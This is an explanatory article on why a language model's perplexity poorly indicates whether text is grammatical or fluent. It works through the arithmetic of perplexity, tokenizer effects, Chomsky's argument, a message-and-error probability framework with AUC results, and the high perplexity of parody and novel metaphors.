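# Why perplexity is an unreliable measure of grammaticality and fluency in language models

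## What perplexity measures, and what grammatical, acceptable and fluent mean

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a passage, and perplexity is low when the words that do come next mostly had high probabilities. Researchers ordinarily use perplexity to compare language models, but many now also use it to grade writing. They run a text through a standard model and, if the perplexity is low, report that the text is fluent or even grammatical. That inference is often wrong. To see why, we need to look at how perplexity is calculated and to distinguish "grammatical", "acceptable" and "fluent", which people tend to use as if they meant the same thing.

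### From token probabilities to perplexity

Most models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "going" might be one token or might split into "go" and "ing". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue" or "clear" is a likely next word and "refrigerator" is not.

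To score a finished text, a program goes through it from left to right and, at each position, looks up the probability the model gave to the token that appears there. The probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities, by the chain rule of probability. For example, if a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25, its probability is 0.0025, or one in 400.

Products like this shrink quickly as a text gets longer, and for a page of text the result is too small for a computer's ordinary arithmetic, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In natural logarithms, the log probability of the four-token text is −1.61 − 0.69 − 2.30 − 1.39 = −5.99. Surprisal is the negative of the log probability, so it is 5.99 for the whole text and 2.30 for the third token, which the model rated least likely.

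Every further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so long texts have tiny probabilities however good they are. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the surprisal over the number of tokens, N, and then undoing the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(total surprisal ÷ N) = (probability of the text)^(−1/N)

In the example, 5.99 divided by 4 is about 1.50, and the exponential of that is about 4.5. Raising 0.0025 to the power of minus one quarter gives the same answer. (The averaging does not remove every effect of length, and short texts still tend to score worse.)

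The perplexity of 4.5 means that, on average, the text was as hard to predict as if each token had been chosen at random from 4.5 equally likely options. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language that has three words, "red", "blue" and "green", any of which can follow any other. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on every possible string. A model trained on text that is mostly "red" gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each, so its perplexity on "red red red red blue" is 1.89.

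Under the same toy model, "red red red red red" has a perplexity of 1.25 and "green blue green blue blue" has a perplexity of 10. The toy language has no grammatical rules, so every string in it is equally well formed. The eightfold difference comes entirely from how common the words are.

### Rating a model and rating a text

As Jurafsky and Martin point out, perplexity depends on both the text and the model. A researcher can therefore compare models on the same text or compare texts using the same model. The calculation is the same in both cases, which is probably why people switch between the two comparisons so easily.

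Perplexity is meant for comparing models on the same text. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and then computed the perplexity of each on 1.5 million words of test text from the same newspaper. A model that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. One that uses the previous word had 170, and one that uses the previous two words had 109. Because the test text was the same for all three, the differences come from the models, not the quality of the *Journal*'s prose. A lower perplexity here means a better model, since the job of a language model is to predict text.

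The other practice is to compare texts using one fixed scoring model. *GenAug* (2020), a paper on training text generators with extra artificial data, gives the perplexity formula for a single piece of text and computes it with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The researchers first trained GPT-2 further on two million reviews, and they remark that outputs less likely to appear among such reviews will typically have higher perplexity. Perplexity therefore tracks how closely a text resembles the scoring model's training text.

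*Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) scores machine-written scientific abstracts with an unmodified GPT-2 and equates lower perplexity with text that is "more fluent and syntactically natural". It therefore rates Meta's Llama-3-8B the most fluent model at simplifying abstracts, with an average perplexity of 16.06. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, describe this practice of treating low perplexity as a sign of good writing and reject it based on experiments with length, repetition and punctuation.

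Two abstracts by different systems can differ in topic, vocabulary, length and tone as well as in grammar, and perplexity combines the effects of all these differences into one average. Lower perplexity is better when judging models, because models are supposed to predict text. Applying the same rule to prose needs a separate argument, because no one thinks good writing is writing in which the reader can guess every word.

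In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), researchers had models rewrite machine-written text in a human style and measured the perplexity of the results with GPT-2. The human-written reference text had a perplexity of 23.69, while the output of the open model Mistral-7B had 9.03. If lower perplexity meant greater fluency, Mistral-7B's output would be far more fluent than the human text. The paper interprets the low score as a sign of over-smooth text, though it allows that part of the gap may reflect a difference in register or more stereotyped sentence structure.

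### Why perplexities from different tokenizers do not compare

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Different models use different tokenizers. If a second model gives the earlier example text the same probability, 0.0025, but its tokenizer cuts the text into six tokens instead of four, the perplexity is 0.0025 to the power of minus one sixth, or about 2.7, compared with about 4.5 for the first model. This makes the second model look much better, although both predicted the text equally well.

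Vocabulary size also affects perplexity. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for how well models fit text from many sources, notes that a model with a larger vocabulary tends to have a higher perplexity because it has to spread its probability over more tokens. A model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary. Its perplexity would be 1,000 with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and 50,000 with one of 50,000, though it would be equally useless in both cases. For the same reason, a model that predicts one character at a time can have a much lower perplexity than one that predicts whole words without being a better model, as The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* warns.

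Perplexity scores can be adjusted to compare models with different tokenizers. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* multiplies the logarithm of each model's perplexity by the number of tokens that model splits the text into, which gives the total surprisal, and then converts the scores to a common token count. A more usual method is to report bits per byte, which is the total surprisal, in base-2 logarithms, divided by the number of bytes in the text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends this measure because it does not depend on the tokenizer.

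Bits per byte is not neutral between tokenizers. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) tests this with models that have learned nothing, which should all get the same score on a neutral measure. Their scores on bits per byte vary with vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, a model that has learned nothing scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000.

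They also measured bits per byte on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP for 85 versions of one network, each trained on the same documents with a different tokenizer. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical member of a pair of near-identical sentences. The correlation between bits per byte and the BLiMP score was +0.02, with an interval from −0.27 to +0.31, so how well a model predicted correct sentences was almost unrelated to how reliably it ranked them above incorrect ones. This result should be read with some caution, because scores varied across these tokenizers by only one to two and a half times the noise between training runs, and a narrow spread makes any correlation hard to find.

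A text's perplexity means little without the name of the model that scored it, because a 20 from GPT-2 and a 20 from Llama are different measurements.

### Four words for a good sentence

A sentence is *grammatical* if its form follows the rules of the language, whatever it means. It is *plausible* if it describes something likely or sensible in the world. A sentence can have either property without the other. "The teaspoon repaired the bridge" is grammatical but implausible. "The child seems sleeping", an example from Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957), is ungrammatical but plausible, since its meaning is clear and children are often asleep.

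A sentence is *acceptable* if native speakers judge it natural. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) points out that this is the property researchers can observe, by asking people, and leaves open whether grammaticality is yes-or-no or comes in degrees. Grammar affects what speakers accept, but so do plausibility and the effort of working a sentence out, as Daultani and Okazaki explain in *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Acceptability Based on Language Models*. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" breaks no rule of English (the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, the mouse died), but most people reject it because they lose track halfway through. It is rarer for speakers to accept an ungrammatical sentence, but "More people have been to Paris than I have" sounds fine to many at first, until they try to say what it compares. Daultani and Okazaki mention that readers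 also accept ungrammatical sentences in poems.

This vocabulary was less settled when the debate began. Chomsky himself, in 1957, glossed "grammatical" as acceptable to a native speaker.

*Fluent* is the loosest of the four terms. Here it means reading smoothly and naturally, which is roughly what people rate when they judge generated text. A sentence can be grammatical and plausible but not fluent, as in "The report that the board received was the report that was the report the board had asked for". It can also be fluent when it could not be true, as in "The moon resigned on Tuesday after a short illness". Published definitions vary a good deal. Daultani and Okazaki treat fluency as another name for acceptability, whereas *GenAug* defines it by how closely a text imitates "grammatically and logically correct human text", which combines grammar, good sense and human style.

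The probability a model gives a sentence depends on several of these properties at once, which is easy to miss when the definitions are this loose. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) observes that model probabilities mix grammaticality with likelihood, and so do quite well on tests of plausibility, where grammar is not the issue. The researchers wanted a detector for grammar alone, so a high score on those tests would have suggested that the detector was also responding to likelihood.

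### Chomsky's argument

The claim that probability is the wrong instrument for grammar is older than any of these models. In *Syntactic Structures*, Noam Chomsky asked what separates the grammatical strings of a language from the rest, and ruled out several answers. One was meaning. Another was what he called a "high order of statistical approximation to English", and against both he used the same two strings:

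- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, yet any speaker of English recognises that only "Colorless green ideas" is grammatical. Chomsky noted that people read it aloud with normal sentence intonation, and learn and remember it more easily. They read the reversal with a falling tone on each word, like a list of unrelated items. But presumably neither string, nor any part of either, had occurred in English conversation, so a statistical model would have to treat them as equally remote from English. He made the same point with single words. A speaker may never have met either "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", but still knows which of them can go there.

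He concluded more broadly that if all strings of a given length were ranked by how closely they approximate English statistically, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be "scattered throughout the list".

The claim about equal remoteness has fared very differently from the claim about scattering. It is false for real language models. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, explains that it would follow only if a model estimated a sentence's probability by counting how often that whole sentence had occurred. Language models have never worked that way. They generalise from parts of sentences in their training data to new sentences, and most of them give Chomsky's sentence a higher probability than its reversal. *Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an early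 demonstration by the computer scientist Fernando Pereira, whose model, built from newspaper text, made the sentence 200,000 times more probable than the reversal. Hao more charitably reads Chomsky as attacking theories of learning that had no account of generalisation, and the builders of language models agree with him on that point.

Scattering has held up much better. In *What can language models tell us about language?*, a lecture to linguists, Futrell (2026) showed GPT-2's probabilities for two pairs of strings. One pair is a new imitation of Chomsky's, which is a safer test because textbooks have quoted the original so often that it may well be in a model's training data. The last column gives each string's surprisal per word.

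| String | Grammatical | Probability under GPT-2 | Bits of surprisal per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snails died the old | no | about 2^−49 | 12.3 |
| The ancient crustaceans expired | yes | about 2^−55 | 13.8 |
| Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily | yes | about 2^−90 | 18.0 |
| Angrily dream thoughts sour flavorless | no | about 2^−93 | 18.6 |

GPT-2 assigns "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" about eight times the probability of its reversal, so it is sensitive to the difference that Chomsky thought no statistical model could detect. But both probabilities are tiny, and a researcher using GPT-2 to grade fluency would reject both strings.

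The ungrammatical four-word string "Snails died the old" is about 64 times more probable than a correct sentence of the same length. No cutoff, on total probability or on the average per word, separates the two grammatical strings from the two ungrammatical ones. Four hand-picked strings cannot show how common such reversals are, but they do show that low perplexity does not guarantee correct grammar and that high perplexity does not prove an error. The likely reason is that a string's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express that message as well as on whether the form is correct. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) work this out formally in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*

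## How meaning and grammar both set a sentence's probability

Hu and colleagues base their framework on two steps in writing a sentence. The writer has something to say, then tries to put it into words, usually correctly but occasionally with a mistake.

### Messages and errors

In the framework, s is a string of words and m is a message that someone might want to express. A third variable, g, records whether they followed the rules of the language (g = 1) or made an error (g = 0). The probability of a string is the sum over all the ways it could have arisen:

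P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every message m and both values of g. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express m. P(g | m) is the probability that they express it correctly or incorrectly, depending on the value of g. P(s | m, g) is the probability that the resulting string is s.

Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording. Paraphrases such as "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" seem to contradict this, so the researchers count the choice of wording, as well as the meaning, as part of the message. The two sentences then express different messages, although they describe the same event. A sentence with a rare synonym or an old-fashioned phrase therefore has an improbable message, even if its content is ordinary.

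A string is grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message, and ungrammatical otherwise. A writer can still produce a grammatical string by mistake, for example by writing "The moon emerges" when they mean several moons.

Most errors produce a string close to the correct one. In the framework, a writer makes an error at a given point with a small probability ε (epsilon), and the K different errors possible there are equally likely. Someone trying to express m therefore makes one particular error with probability about ε/K, two particular errors with probability about (ε/K)², and so on.

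### Two approximations

For a grammatical string, the sum contains one large term, (1 − ε) × P(m), which is the probability that someone wanted to express its message and did so correctly. The other terms come from people who meant something else and slipped, and each of them contains ε/K or a higher power of it. These terms are negligible if errors are rare and no similar sentence has a vastly more probable message. Since 1 − ε is close to 1, this leaves:

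P(grammatical string) ≈ P(its message)

An ungrammatical string has no message of its own, so every term in its sum comes from an error. Messages two or more errors away contribute very little, because their terms contain (ε/K)² or less. If we drop them, we get:

P(ungrammatical string) ≈ (ε/K) × P(messages one error away)

Suppose the error rate ε is 0.01 and there are K = 10 possible errors, so ε/K is 0.001. If the message of "The dog is barking" has a probability of 10⁻⁸, the faulty version "The dog are barking" has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. "The glacier forgave the bassoonist" contains no error, but hardly anyone will ever want to say it. If its message has a probability of 10⁻¹², the sentence has about the same probability, which makes the faulty sentence about ten times as probable as this grammatical one. These numbers are invented, but the same reversal happens whenever the faulty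 sentence's message is more than K/ε times as probable as the grammatical sentence's message. Here K/ε is 1,000.

Perplexity makes the error still harder to detect because it averages surprisal over all the tokens. An error that makes a text 1,000 times less probable adds about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) to its total surprisal, whatever its length. This doubles the perplexity of a 10-token sentence, but raises that of a 20-token sentence by 41% and that of a 100-token paragraph by only 7%. Differences in style can have a much larger effect. In the rewriting experiment described earlier, the human reference text had 2.6 times the perplexity of Mistral-7B's output.

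### The moon example

Hu and colleagues illustrate the framework with eight strings, made by combining "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". The three grammatical strings are "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". Each of the other five differs from at least one of these by one word.

| Ungrammatical string | Grammatical strings one word away |
|---|---|
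| The moon emerge | The moon emerges; The moons emerge |
| The moons emerges | The moon emerges; The moons emerge |
| A moon emerge | A moon emerges |
| A moons emerges | A moon emerges |
| A moons emerge | The moons emerge |

The Earth has one moon, so people write about "the moon" far more often than "a moon", and about "a moon" more often than several moons. Under the second approximation, the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" should get most of its probability from the very common message of "The moon emerges". "The moons emerge" is grammatical, but its message is rare.

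GPT-2's surprisals fit this account. The three grammatical strings had lower surprisal on average than the five ungrammatical ones, so it was sensitive to grammar. But strings with the singular "moon" also tended to have lower surprisal, and the correct "The moons emerge" had higher surprisal than the incorrect "The moon emerge".

These two strings differ by a single word, like many of the paired sentences in BLiMP. Researchers call a pair like this, of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, a minimal pair. Hu and colleagues count all seven pairings in the table as minimal pairs, but their own definition is stricter. It requires the ungrammatical string to be almost certainly an attempt at the grammatical string's message, and "The moon emerge" cannot almost certainly be an attempt at two different messages. Two sentences that differ by only one word therefore don't necessarily share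 a message.

### Three predictions

Under the second approximation, an ungrammatical string's log probability is that of its grammatical counterpart minus a roughly constant penalty. The two log probabilities should therefore rise and fall together across minimal pairs. If probability reflected grammar alone, all ungrammatical strings would instead have about the same probability, close to zero.

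Hu and colleagues tested this on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and two models trained on Chinese text for Chinese. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair correlated strongly. The correlation was generally weaker when the sentences were further apart in meaning, which the researchers measured with a separate model that turns sentences into numerical vectors. The framework predicts both results, but neither is strong evidence for it. Almost any theory would predict similar scores for two sentences of similar length that share nearly all their words, and sentences that are further apart in meaning usually share fewer words.

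The second prediction is that the difference between people's ratings of the two sentences in a minimal pair should correlate with the difference between the sentences' log probabilities. This follows if ratings depend on how plausible the message is and how many errors people notice, because the effect of the message then cancels out within a pair. To test this, Hu and colleagues took 1,883 English pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs based on a syntax textbook. Native speakers had already rated each sentence on its own, on a seven-point scale.

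In some of these pairs, the two sentences had little in common. One pair matched "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence" with a grammatical sentence about falling apples. The researchers therefore dropped the quarter of the pairs that differed most in wording. In the rest, differences in rating correlated with differences in log probability in both English and Chinese. The framework also predicts a weaker correlation for pairs that are further apart in meaning, and this appeared in English but not clearly in Chinese. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including that the Chinese pairs varied less in how far apart their meanings were and that the model used to measure meaning in Chinese may have been worse.

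The third prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they do not come in pairs. This prediction matters most for perplexity, because someone who grades a text by its perplexity has no faulty or corrected version to compare it with.

### How message probabilities limit separation

According to the two approximations, a grammatical sentence will have a higher probability than an ungrammatical one unless the message behind the ungrammatical sentence is more than K/ε times as probable as the message behind the grammatical one. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a grammatical sentence drawn at random from a large collection has a higher probability than an ungrammatical one drawn the same way. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

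The highest possible AUC depends on how much the messages vary in probability. Suppose again that an error divides a sentence's probability by an invented factor of 1,000, and that the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences draw on the same range of messages. If the base-10 logarithms of the message probabilities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the difference between two random messages has a standard deviation of σ√2. The AUC is then Φ(3 / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

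| Standard deviation of message probabilities, in powers of ten | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.58 |

In all four rows, the model would choose correctly in every true minimal pair, because the two sentences share a message and the faulty one is always 1,000 times less probable. Its sensitivity to grammar stays the same, and only the variety of messages changes.

Grammatical sentences can differ enormously in probability. In Futrell's table above, GPT-2 gave "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 34 billion times the probability of "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily", though both are grammatical.

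If the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences express the same messages, the AUC must be above 0.5, though Hu and colleagues note that it might be only slightly higher. If the ungrammatical sentences express more probable messages, the AUC can fall below 0.5.

If a model gives an ungrammatical string any probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences also have a lower total probability than that string. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so at most 1/p of them can have a probability of p or more. For example, no more than a million strings can have a probability of at least one in a million, but a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences because there is no longest one. Perplexity largely avoids this problem because it averages over length, but it still varies with the message a sentence conveys.

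### The separation test

Hu and colleagues measured the AUC of GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B on five English datasets. Three of these, BLiMP, SCaMP and SyntaxGym, consist of minimal pairs. The other two were the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences and CoLA, a collection of single sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The messages range widely: SyntaxGym's designers avoided implausible sentences, whereas half of SCaMP is implausible on purpose. For this test the researchers ignored the pairings and scored every sentence by itself, in five ways:

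- the total log probability
- the total log probability compared with what the string would get if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely
- the total log probability minus the log unigram probabilities of the tokens, which reflect only how common each token is
- the same difference divided by the number of tokens, a score known as SLOR
- the mean log probability per token

The last of these is perplexity in another form. It ranks sentences in the same order, so both have the same AUC.

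No combination of model and score had an AUC above 0.75. An AUC of 0.75 means that a random ungrammatical sentence scores higher than a random grammatical one a quarter of the time. SLOR and the mean log probability consistently did better than the other three scores, so correcting for length helped somewhat. When the researchers compared the sentences within their original minimal pairs, the same models scored the grammatical one higher about 80% of the time.

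*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* reports similar results for six more recent open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, using the mean log probability. On BLiMP, the models chose correctly in 75% to 80% of pairs, but their AUC was only about 0.58 to 0.62. It was about 0.62 to 0.70 on CoLA, and on SyntaxGym it was barely better than guessing. The contrast is sharpest for individual rules in BLiMP:

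| Rule | Correct choices in pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("The cats licked themselves", not "itself") | 98–99% | 0.65–0.69 |
| Agreement between determiner and noun | 91–93% | 0.63–0.67 |
| Agreement between subject and verb | 79–88% | 0.60–0.64 |
| Dependencies between a question word and its gap | 67–78% | 0.54–0.60 |

The models almost always chose correctly between "themselves" and "itself". Yet when the same sentences were pooled, their scores separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones only slightly better than chance. The framework's explanation is that a wrong reflexive does lower a sentence's probability, but by less than probability varies between sentences with different messages.

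On a Russian collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, the four models tested had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.47. The unacceptable sentences were, if anything, slightly more predictable than the acceptable ones, as Hu and colleagues had said was possible. Filtering such a collection for good grammar would therefore have worked better by keeping the high-perplexity sentences than by keeping the low-perplexity ones.

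Bigger models may not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues expect better models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences somewhat better, because such models should give errors less probability and, if anything, vary less in the probabilities they give to plausible messages. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality* reports mixed evidence. The larger Llama and Gemma models did slightly better than the smaller ones in Swedish and Dutch, but on BLiMP the 8-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 1-billion-parameter one, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models had the same AUC.

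Critics of using probability to measure grammar have found the same overlap with a different method. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, started with 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and made several versions of each. One version reversed the last two words to give "water cold", which is ungrammatical. Another ended in "cold tears", which is odd, though tears can be drunk, and another in "cold laptops", which makes no sense.

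Leivada and colleagues reasoned that if probability tracks grammar, the reversed sentences should raise surprisal the most. Across eight models, the senseless but grammatical sentences consistently raised it more than the reversed ones did, and the merely odd sentences raised it about as much as the reversed ones.

We would expect this from the framework. "A glass of water cold" gets the word order wrong in a phrase people often say, whereas "a glass of cold laptops" is grammatical but means something almost nobody wants to say. The two groups disagree about whether comparing sentences within pairs can reveal what a model has learned about grammar, but they agree that the probability of a single sentence cannot show whether it is grammatical.

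### Why models that write well can fail the test

Modern language models almost always produce grammatical sentences. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the low AUCs therefore seem counterintuitive, since one might expect a model that rarely writes ungrammatical sentences to give them low scores.

How often a model writes ungrammatically depends on the total probability of all ungrammatical strings, while the AUC depends on how the probabilities of individual strings compare. In the invented example the error rate is 0.01, so about 99 of every 100 sentences the model writes will be grammatical. Yet the model gives "The dog are barking" ten times the probability of "The glacier forgave the bassoonist". It would write the first about once in a hundred billion sentences and the second about once in a trillion, so this misranking has almost no effect on its output.

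The test also contains a very different mix of sentences from ordinary text. Most sentences a model writes express things people commonly say, but a test set may contain thousands of grammatical sentences that nobody would say, because researchers often generate them from templates. About half of the test sentences are ungrammatical, and many of those contain only one small error. The test therefore concentrates on cases where message and grammar are most likely to conflict.

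A theorem from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech seems at first to contradict all this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model that rarely generates errors must also be good at telling valid text from invalid text by a simple cutoff on probability. Their result is an inequality:

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification − |V|/|E| − δ

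Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and invalid strings, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. They argue that δ is small after a model's initial training. If the last two terms are negligible and 1% of the model's output is invalid, the cutoff misclassifies at most 0.5% of strings.

The theorem, however, applies to a mixture of half natural text and half randomly chosen errors, with every possible error equally likely. If "invalid" means ungrammatical, nearly all of those errors will be jumbles of words that no one would produce by a single slip, and a probability cutoff can catch these easily. Natural text also contains few sentences like the one about the glacier. The theorem is therefore compatible with the low AUCs. Together they suggest that, as a check on grammar, perplexity can flag word salad among ordinary sentences but is unreliable for small errors and unusual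 messages.

A low AUC also does not show that the model lacks knowledge of grammar. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) fitted simple detectors to the internal states of 25 models, using improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. On other sentences, these detectors were at most about three percentage points less accurate than detectors fitted to an ordinary mixture. The models evidently hold information about grammar that is hard to recover from a sentence's probability.

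### Where the assumptions could fail

The framework treats the error rate as roughly the same for every message. Hu and colleagues mention an exception for sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, like the earlier one about the mouse, the cat and the dog. People who attempt such a sentence probably make mistakes more often than usual. If most of them make the same mistake, the faulty version could be more probable than the correct one, even though both express the same message.

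It also treats all K errors as equally likely, which is a simplification. People often give a verb the wrong ending but seldom put a random noun in its place. For common errors the true penalty is milder than ε/K, so sentences that contain them will score better than the formula predicts.

A third assumption is that a grammatical string has no close neighbour with a much more probable message. "He went to the stork" violates this assumption. Suppose its message has a probability of 10⁻¹², and the message of "He went to the store" has a probability of 10⁻⁸. If an error again makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, people who meant "store" but made a mistake contribute 10⁻¹¹ to the probability of the "stork" sentence, ten times as much as people who meant the bird. Most of this grammatical sentence's probability therefore comes from mistakes.

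The predictions also hold only for models whose probabilities roughly match those of real text. That is a reasonable assumption for the models Hu and colleagues tested, which had been trained only to predict text. Chat assistants are further trained to follow instructions, which changes their next-token probabilities in ways unrelated to how often people say things. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality* excludes such models for this reason.

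A more basic difficulty is that nobody can measure a message's probability separately from that of the sentence expressing it. Each message is defined as having one correct wording, so a grammatical sentence is almost by definition as probable as its message. If a grammatical sentence scores badly, a defender of the framework can always attribute the score to an improbable message, and no observation could show otherwise. The third prediction is also hard to refute, because it is only that separation may be poor. The AUCs, however, are calculated directly from the models' scores, so they would be just as low if the framework's explanation turned out to be wrong.

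## Valid text with high perplexity: parody, literature and odd meanings

Under Hu and colleagues' framework, a grammatical sentence gets a low probability when hardly anyone would want to express its message. Comic writers, poets and novelists try to say things nobody has said before, or to say familiar things in new words, and their published work contains few accidental errors. We would therefore expect it to have high perplexity without being badly written, and researchers have now measured this for several kinds of text.

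### Parody and satirical headlines

From 1982 to 2024, the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest invited people to write a terrible opening sentence for an imaginary novel. It took its name from Edward Bulwer-Lytton, whose 1830 novel *Paul Clifford* begins "It was a dark and stormy night; the rain fell in torrents". In *Dark & Stormy*, Govindarajan and Biester (2026) studied 1,778 sentences from the contest's website.

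One entry that Govindarajan and Biester reproduce begins "It was a dark and stormy roast" and has baristas filling cups "in black torrents". A model trained on text that includes the famous opening probably assigns "night" such a high probability that little is left for "roast" or any other noun. But "roast" is grammatical there, and people do talk about dark roasts. The surprise is deliberate, since the joke only works on readers who also expect "night".

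Govindarajan and Biester used a small version of Google's Gemma 3 to count highly surprising tokens, which they defined as those outside the 1,000 that the model ranked most likely at that point. The contest sentences averaged 5.1 such tokens, compared with 2.0 for sentences in a collection of puns, satire and short jokes. In the jokes, these tokens came mostly in the first half, with a small peak at the end, while in the contest sentences they were spread more evenly.

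A token outside the top 1,000 has a probability below one in 1,000, because at least 1,000 other tokens are at least as probable and the probabilities add up to 1. Its surprisal is therefore at least 6.9, the same as that of the invented grammatical error in the previous section. A well-chosen word can thus raise a sentence's perplexity as much as a mistake does.

These counts do not show that the contest sentences have higher perplexity than the jokes. Govindarajan and Biester did not compare perplexities, and the contest sentences are much longer, averaging 70.5 tokens compared with 19.0. The contest sentences had about 7 highly surprising tokens per 100, and the jokes about 10.5. In a contest sentence of average length, the 5.1 highly surprising tokens multiply the perplexity by at least 1.6, compared with what it would be if the model had predicted those tokens with certainty. For an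 average joke, the factor is at least 2.1. Both kinds of humour depend on words to which the model gave low probability, but these words make up a smaller share of the long parodies.

The contest sentences also had more adjective-noun pairs, with 2.7 per sentence compared with 0.77 in ordinary opening sentences of novels and 0.55 in the jokes. Length again explains most of this difference, so the rarity of the pairs is better evidence. Of the distinct pairs in the contest sentences, 10% occurred fewer than 100 times in DCLM, compared with 4% for the novel openings and 6% for the jokes. DCLM is a large collection of text for training language models.

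Some of the contest's word pairs occurred fewer than ten times, including "indigent zucchini", "albino apricots" and "tasty blowfly". These are well formed, but their meanings are odd. "Helpless patrolman" is on the same list although its meaning is ordinary, so a phrase can be rare simply because people seldom have occasion to use it.

Language models can write surprising text too. When Govindarajan and Biester asked GPT-5 for contest entries, its sentences were about as long as the human ones but had 9.2 highly surprising tokens each on average, with word pairs such as "tragic omelet" and "unblinking monocle". In the rewriting experiment described earlier, by contrast, machine-written text was much more predictable than the human reference text. The predictability of a model's output appears to depend heavily on the writing task.

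Satirical headlines allow a closer comparison because they can be almost identical to serious ones. In *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted despite Making Serious Advances"*, West and Horvitz (2019) collected such pairs through an online game called Unfun.me. Players changed a satirical headline as little as possible to make other players believe it was serious. For example, replacing "despite" with "after" in the paper's own title removes the joke.

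Peyrard, Borges and colleagues (2021), in *Laughing Heads*, note that earlier tests of humour detectors usually took the humorous and serious texts from entirely different sources. A detector can then do well by recognising the source instead of the joke. Govindarajan and Biester report that *Laughing Heads* found that humorous headlines tend to have higher perplexity. This tendency does not mean that perplexity alone can identify a satirical headline. A headline's subject may affect its probability more than a joke does, just as a sentence's message can affect its probability more than a grammatical error does.

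The most surprising word in a headline need not be the funny one. A joke can depend on a common word such as "despite", while an unfamiliar name elsewhere in the headline may be harder to predict. Govindarajan and Biester similarly warn that their own counts do not show that the surprising words are the funny ones. They also cite later work in which replacing improbable words with more predictable ones could remove the humour, which is a risk when editing a comic text to lower its perplexity.

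### New metaphors

Many metaphors, such as "attacking" an argument, are so familiar that we hardly notice them, but others are new, like "arrested" in "The arrested water shone and danced". In *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) examined whether words in new metaphors have higher surprisal. Their main collection contained 15,155 metaphorical words from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. Earlier researchers had shown people four of these words at a time and asked which was the most novel and which the most conventional.

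Under the smallest version of GPT-2, a randomly chosen word from a novel metaphor had higher surprisal than one from a conventional metaphor 82% of the time. Word rarity could explain part of this, because rarer words tend to get higher novelty ratings. To control for word frequency, Momen and colleagues also used 104 pairs of sentences from a brain-imaging study. Both sentences in a pair end in the same word, but one uses it in a conventional metaphor and the other in a novel one.

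The new metaphors still tended to be more surprising than the conventional ones. The AUC for telling the two apart by surprisal was 0.64 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.75 for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Within each family, surprisal separated these controlled pairs better in the larger models. Better models therefore may not narrow the perplexity gap between original and conventional writing.

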